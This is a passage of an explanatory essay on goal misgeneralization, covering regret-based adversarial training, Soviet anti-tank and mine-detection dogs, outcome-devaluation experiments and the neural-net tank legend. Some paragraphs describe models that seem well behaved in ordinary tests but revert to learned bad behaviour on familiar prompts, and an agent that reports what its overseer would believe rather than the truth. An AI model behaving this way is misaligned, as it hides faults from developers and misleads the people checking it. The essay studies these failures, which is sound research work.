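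Barzdukas and colleagues planted both characters themselves, and they present the experiment as proof that such a failure can happen, not as a model of how it arises naturally. Refusing to answer is also a weak example of an alternative goal. The experiment is better evidence that the last stage of training can select one of several behaviours a model already has without changing what those behaviours do elsewhere.

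IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. The models' safe behavior came to depend on a request's style instead of its content. A model like this could pass an audit written in formal language and then fail with users who make typing errors. The researchers deliberately put loopholes in the training, so faulty rewards may have contributed to this behavior.

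Reinforcement learning does not always increase reliance on such cues. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tracked models as they trained on problems with checkable answers. It measured their reliance on irrelevant features by comparing their scores on a standard mathematics test and an altered version of it. This reliance tended to fall as the models' written reasoning affected their answers more. In mathematics, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer usually loses the reward, so training discourages the shortcut in many more situations than the CoinRun levels did.

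### Varied training and worst-case training

The usual remedy is to include training situations in which pursuing the proxy does not lead to the target. The share an agent needs depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated mazes and varied the share of these situations from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. About 1 percent was enough when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The agents needed around 10 percent when the proxy was the corner of the maze, or keys in a game with chests.

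Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare situations count for little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative that uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent got. An adversary chooses the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes but 90% of the mazes the agent faces after training. The table compares two invented agents.

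| Agent | Average regret in training | Worst regret in any maze | Average regret in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Seeks the corner perfectly | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 |

Average reward favours the agent that seeks the corner. Worst-case regret favours the one that seeks the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this holds in general. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε loses at most ε in any maze, so it loses at most ε on average over any mixture of mazes, including the mixture it meets in use. The adversary has to maximize regret because an adversary that minimized reward could keep choosing impossible mazes, from which no agent can learn anything.

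Real adversaries are less thorough, and the researchers tested two. The simpler one stored mazes with high estimated regret and reused them. The other also made random edits to stored mazes. With the cheese in the corner, both kept the agent pursuing the intended goal when only 1 percent of the generated mazes distinguished that goal from the wrong one. The editing adversary did so in every game, even at one maze in 100,000, but only when it was given the best possible score for each maze.

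Usually nobody knows that score, so the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom reached a high score by chance when chests were rare, so the estimates were too low and the adversary chose the wrong mazes. The editing method then did worse than ordinary random training. If the generator never produced a maze that separated the goals, the adversary could find one only by creating it through edits.

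Related remedies exist for language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a second model judged whether each tool use was necessary, and rewards based on its judgements largely stopped the unnecessary use without hurting performance. *EVOKE* (2026) keeps the situation the same and changes the instruction. At an online checkout, for example, an agent told to buy now should place the order, while one told to revise its selection should go back to the cart. An agent that has only learned to click "order" at every checkout will get the second case wrong.

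Rewarding individual steps gives more frequent feedback, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check each step separately. No one has shown that rewarding individual steps reveals when an agent is pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, because every step may look reasonable.

Some remedies may hide a problem without removing it. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Evans's team worked with models that had learned bad behaviour from harmful training data. They tried mixing in good data and giving the models corrective training afterwards. The models then seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training material. This is not goal misgeneralization in the strict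 sense, because the training data were harmful, but ordinary tests could mislead a developer checking a repaired agent in the same way.

Every remedy that adds new training situations also needs someone to reward the agent correctly in them. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with an engineer marking its answers. If the engineer is right about every training example, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults the engineer would miss, and adding that code to the training would not help, because the engineer would mark the answers wrongly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent in such a case. The proof does not rule out methods that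 examine the inside of the network, or a training process that happens to favour honesty.

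## Which animal cases count as goal misgeneralization

Researchers can read the code that rewards a simulated agent, but they have to use manuals, trial reports and memories to piece together how the military animals were rewarded. The three questions about feedback, competence and an identifiable alternative still apply.

Shah and colleagues' examples provide a further check, because in all of them the unintended goal already fitted the agent's behaviour in training. If an animal does something in battle that would not have been rewarded in training, it has not carried a learned goal into a new setting.

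| Case | Correct feedback? | Still competent? | Identifiable alternative? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank dogs that approached any tank | Only if the practice tank stood for an enemy tank | Yes | Any tank | Disputed, probably not |
| Anti-tank dogs that fled | Apparently | At fleeing, not at attacking | Shelter or the handler, but not learned as a way to earn food under tanks | No |
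| Mine dogs that sat at empty holes | Mostly | Yes | Traces of digging | Yes |
| Dogs that followed handlers who paid only for real finds | Yes | Yes | The handler's movements | Yes, if the dog made the mistake and not the handler |
| Dogs that followed handlers who paid for agreement | No | Yes | The handler's movements | No, reward misspecification |
| Dogs trained on simulants | Only if the simulant smelled enough like the explosive | At searching, not at recognizing explosives | The simulant's odour | Mostly no |
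| Cat Island dogs | No | At finding meat and familiar men | Meat and familiar men | No |

### Sitting at an empty hole

The mine dogs best fit goal misgeneralization, because the empty-hole test isolated the cue they were following, and sitting at loosened soil had also earned them food in training.

One argument against this classification is that the Army partly wanted the behaviour. Its 1973 manual told trainers to reward dogs at holes with loose soil inside, because the same dogs were supposed to find tunnels. A dog trained this way was doing what it had learned when it sat at an empty hole. But the manual appeared about three years after the empty-hole test, in which the dogs had learned to sit beside mines.

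The mines buried too deep to smell are harder to classify, because a dog could earn food there only by following signs of digging. Under a strict reading of the definition, the food was still correct feedback, but the trainers were partly to blame because they had set a task that the right strategy could not solve.

Only the false alerts clearly count as goal misgeneralization. A dog that walked over an old mine may have had nothing to smell. If so, the miss was a capability failure, regardless of which cue the dog preferred.

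### Whose tank was it?

A dog that crawled under a Soviet tank in battle looks like a perfect example until one asks what its trainers had paid for.

In training, a Soviet tank stood in for an enemy tank. The trainers wanted the dog to go under it and fed the dog for doing so, so every reward was correct in that situation. The rules "go under enemy tanks" and "go under any tank" called for the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in battle, and the dog had learned the second rule.

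But if the dog was meant to attack only enemy tanks, it had to learn to leave Soviet tanks alone, and its trainers fed it for going under them. The agent that ran past the coin could see the coin in its new place. A dog in battle might meet the same model of tank it had eaten under, with the same smell and noise, and have no way to tell that the tank no longer stood in for an enemy one. Even an ideal learner could not have worked that out from the training. This seems the stronger argument, and it makes the case reward misspecification.

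The training may also have worked as intended. The 1942 instructions made commanders responsible for keeping the dogs away from Soviet tanks. If the army never expected the dogs to tell Soviet tanks from enemy ones, the dogs had learned what it wanted, and an explosion under a Soviet tank was a commander's mistake.

A dog that had practised only under a captured German tank, as the 1942 instructions preferred, would be a different case. Its feedback would have been correct on any reading, so if it later went under a T-34, that would count as goal misgeneralization. No known record describes such a dog.

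A reward covers only the situations that occurred. To decide what the Soviet trainers meant to reward, we have to imagine what they would have done with a friendly tank fighting beside an enemy one. In CoinRun, we can answer that kind of question from the reward code, but the Soviet trainers left no equivalent.

### Flight, handlers and stand-ins

The dogs that fled fail Shah and colleagues' further check, because running back to the trench would not have been rewarded in an exercise where the food was under a tank. But handlers at the front probably fed the dogs in or near the trenches, so some dogs may have learned to expect food there. In that case, the meals were a second reward that competed with the first, and the fault was in the feedback. The dogs may also have fled from fear of shellfire, which they did not need to learn.

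Other cases have mixed causes. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* sensibly proposes sorting failures by whether incorrect training rewards or the learner's inductive biases were mainly to blame, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty goal specification and bad generalization can occur together. A likely example is a detection dog whose handler rewards only real finds during practice but, on the road, rewards the dog for matching his own guesses. Without a record of the rewards, nobody can say which ones taught the dog to watch him.

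Clever Hans counts as goal misgeneralization under one of the two standard definitions but not the other. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers him because he tapped competently while following the wrong cue. Shah and colleagues also require that the learner could have done the intended task. There is no sign that a little more teaching would have enabled Hans to multiply, so his case is a capability failure under their definition. A drug dog that follows the wrong cue can meet both definitions, because it is able to smell drugs.

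The dogs that trained on simulated explosives and then ignored real ones failed to recognize the real explosives. They weren't choosing simulants instead, because the containers with real explosives held no simulant to pursue. Kane and colleagues' dogs that alerted to PVC are a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. PVC shares a chemical with some explosives, and the researchers would need to present that chemical alone to confirm that it was the proxy cue.

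The Cat Island case fails the first question because the dogs often earned meat just for finding it. There was also no common scent to detect, so no dog could have had the ability that Shah and colleagues require.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

These verdicts assume that it makes sense to attribute to a dog a goal such as reaching loosened soil. The main objection is that the dog wanted food throughout, so its mistake at an empty hole was a false belief about where to get food, not a wrong goal.

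In *How to read minds in behavior*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) explains why it is hard to settle this by watching the dog. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we already know what it thinks, and vice versa. An observer can therefore defend almost any claim about what an animal wants by changing the beliefs they attribute to it. In Bennett's deliberately absurd example, an animal screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will kill the eagle.

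Bennett guards against such stories mainly by holding that an animal's basic desires stay fairly constant unless something visible, such as a large meal, changes them. This favours the objection, because hunger explains what the dog did both before and during the test, whereas a desire for loosened soil has to be invented just to explain the test.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reach a similar view of animals while discussing language models. We can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can learn about its beliefs from its actions. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. The objection is therefore more convincing for a dog than it would be for a language model.

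It also matters in practice, because evidence should correct a mistaken belief. Three dogs might sit at empty holes, each for a different reason.

| Why the dog sits | The food now disgusts it, and none appears during the test | Empty holes never pay, over many trials |
|---|---|---|
| It wants food and expects sitting there to earn it | Sits less from the start | Stops |
| It has a habit of sitting at loosened soil | Goes on sitting at first | Stops gradually |
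| It has come to like loosened soil for its own sake | Goes on sitting | Goes on sitting |

However, the dog's goal stayed the same but was never the trainers' goal, which is a problem for the objection. The trainers wanted to find mines, which for the dog was at most a way to get fed. If "goal" means what the dog ultimately wanted, training never gave it the intended goal, even when the training worked perfectly.

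### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts to get a result by making that result unattractive, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another.

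The researchers then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the other food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less.

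The experimenters had to withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now had a bad result. Without the pellets, a rat would press less only if it combined two things it had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were now disgusting. The control group showed that illness or a lost appetite for some food did not reduce pressing in general. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the other group's.

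Behaviour that responds to devaluation in this way is called goal-directed. A habit is a response that the surroundings trigger without any thought of the result, so it should continue even after devaluation. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, goal-directed actions can become habits with long practice. A mine dog that has sat beside thousands of targets may now do so out of habit.

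*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a parallel in reinforcement learning. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its actions, so it can respond at once when an outcome loses its value. A model-free agent relies on stored action values, which don't change until it experiences the devalued outcome. The match with animals is not exact. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts attribute habits to repetition alone, and that habit and goal-directed control can jointly produce the same action.

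### What the test could settle about a mine dog

*Place vs. Response Learning* explains that researchers have used devaluation on rats running mazes as well as rats pressing levers, and a maze is closer to a dog's search. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a recent experiment that gave rats food pellets and a sugar solution as rewards and made only one of the two rewards sickening. An examiner could adapt this design for a mine dog. Suppose the dog had earned meat for sitting at mines and biscuits for stopping at trip wires. The examiner would make meat unappealing to the dog, then run it past empty holes and trip wires without feeding it.

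If the dog sat less at the holes but still stopped at the wires, it had been sitting to get meat, and the objection would be right about that dog. If it sat as often as before, the sitting was probably a habit, and it would be wrong to say that the dog believed food was available.

If meat stopped working as a reward, a dog that follows mine odour to earn it and a dog that follows loosened soil to earn it should both lose interest, so the result would not identify the proxy cue. Telling the two dogs apart requires a decoy, such as loosened soil with no mine under it.

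The answer might also depend on which part of the work the examiner measured. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and eight others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the first group performed the second action less but the first action just as much. In another experiment, the first action declined only after the rats had tasted the sugar again. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports a similar difference, in which rats kept pressing a lever for a devalued food but visited the food tray less. A dog might likewise keep searching keenly for meat it no longer wanted, and only its sitting would change.

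A negative result is also hard to interpret because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing, as Heyes and Dickinson (1995) warn in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. For instance, making rats thirsty alters how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have previously tasted it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson don't think any single experiment can be decisive.

They also describe behaviour that fits neither a sensible belief nor a sensible desire. A pigeon had learned that a small light signalled food, and it pecked at the light. The researchers then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The bird eventually stopped pecking, so the food returned, which made the light attractive again, and the pecking resumed. A dog that sits at an empty hole may likewise be drawn to a sign of food without believing that sitting there will produce it.

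### The reply from behaviour

Shah and colleagues can answer the objection without any of these experiments, because their definition concerns behaviour, not desires. By that definition, the mine dogs are a case of goal misgeneralization whether they wanted food and were mistaken about how to get it, acted from habit, or liked loosened soil.

The reply succeeds, but it leaves a definition that groups together failures that need different fixes. For example, a misinformed dog needs training with some empty holes that earn no reward, while a dog that likes digging for its own sake may need a different job.

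*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes ways to find out why an AI agent keeps responding after the outcome has lost its value. The cause could be excess habit or a deficit in goal-directed control. If it is habit, the problem should appear only after extended training, the agent should still predict correctly which outcome each response produces, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should restore its sensitivity to the outcome's value. This last test works only if researchers can separate the agent's habits from its planning, and nobody could have attempted it on a working mine dog.

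### Where dogs and agents differ

The objection also points to a difference between rewards for animals and rewards in software. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which an AI safety textbook from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA summarizes, compares reinforcement learning to breeding. If someone told a hundred dogs to sit, bred from those that did, killed the rest and repeated the process, the eventual dogs would sit on command although none of them had ever received a biscuit. Reward in software likewise makes some behaviour more likely without being something the agent consumes or wants. The agent that followed the anti-expert carried on even though it received its falling reward as an input, whereas a hungry dog would probably have looked for a better guide.

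Dogs also have fears and drives that don't come from training. This matters most for the anti-tank dogs, because fear of shellfire could outweigh whatever they had learned about tanks. It matters much less for a mine dog on a quiet test trail. An agent in a simple game starts with no such fears, so a researcher can more safely attribute its wrong turn to training.

Goal misgeneralization can occur while an animal or agent is still learning, so it can occur in working dogs even though their trainers can notice and correct faults. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave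 some standing. In a second version, trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, and the agent could not recover. A mine dog that sits at an empty hole can try again, like the agent in the first version, but an anti-tank dog that goes under the wrong tank cannot, because the explosives it carries kill it.

The sample is also small. Four of eight dogs sat at empty holes, so the true share among similarly trained dogs could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. This result shows that the failure happens but gives little idea of how often, whereas researchers can test simulated agents by the hundred and estimate the rate more precisely.

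Finally, the records are biased towards good stories. Trainers had much more reason to tell others about a dog that learned a comical wrong cue than to write down an ordinary failure with no obvious cause. We should therefore be more suspicious of a case the more neatly it illustrates the theory.

### The other tank story

AI researchers tell their own story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

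*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes the writer Gwern Branwen's search for the origin of the story. The versions disagree on most details. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 version, the tanks appeared on a sunny day, while in the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version they appeared on cloudy days. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Other versions replace the weather with the angle of the shadows, or the hidden tanks with plywood copies. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. None of the versions traces back to a report of the experiment.

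Branwen thinks the story grew from a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked. In 2013, Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He had suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not mention anyone checking this. The talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who in 1964 published work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Preliminary studies for the project had described a processing step that removed overall brightness. If this was the system Fredkin heard about, it probably could not have made the mistake he suggested.

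The diesel story may have grown in the same way. Soviet dogs did train under tanks and endanger their own side, just as Kanal and Randall did build a tank detector, but in both cases retellings presented a plausible explanation as established fact. Branwen, who searched carefully for the source of the neural-network story, begins a list of real examples to use instead with the Soviet anti-tank dogs, which supposedly recognized the smell of fuel or the fuel canisters.

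### What a doubtful anecdote is good for

Branwen would stop telling the neural-network story, because it doesn't show how common or serious such errors are, and because researchers who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. Branwen is right about the story's use as evidence, since retelling a rumour doesn't make it better supported, and nobody can check how many photographs there were or whether brightness really explained the result.

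An anecdote can still explain an idea or suggest an experiment. Fredkin's question was good whatever the answer, and anyone with the photographs could have tested it by evening out their brightness.

Putting "suppose" in front of a story is a simple way to check whether an argument depends on the story being true. The Soviet dogs could be imaginary and still illustrate that correct rewards can leave the goal undetermined, just as the cheese in the corner of the maze does. But an argument that armies have had this problem in practice requires a documented case, such as Romba's dogs at the empty holes.

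Documented cases also include details that someone inventing a story would be unlikely to think of. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. His program identified the insects surprisingly well, but a map of what it was responding to showed that it was relying on the bubbles. Dietterich already knew the tank story by then. His mistake led him to advise randomizing the order of the photographs, even without knowing what needs controlling.
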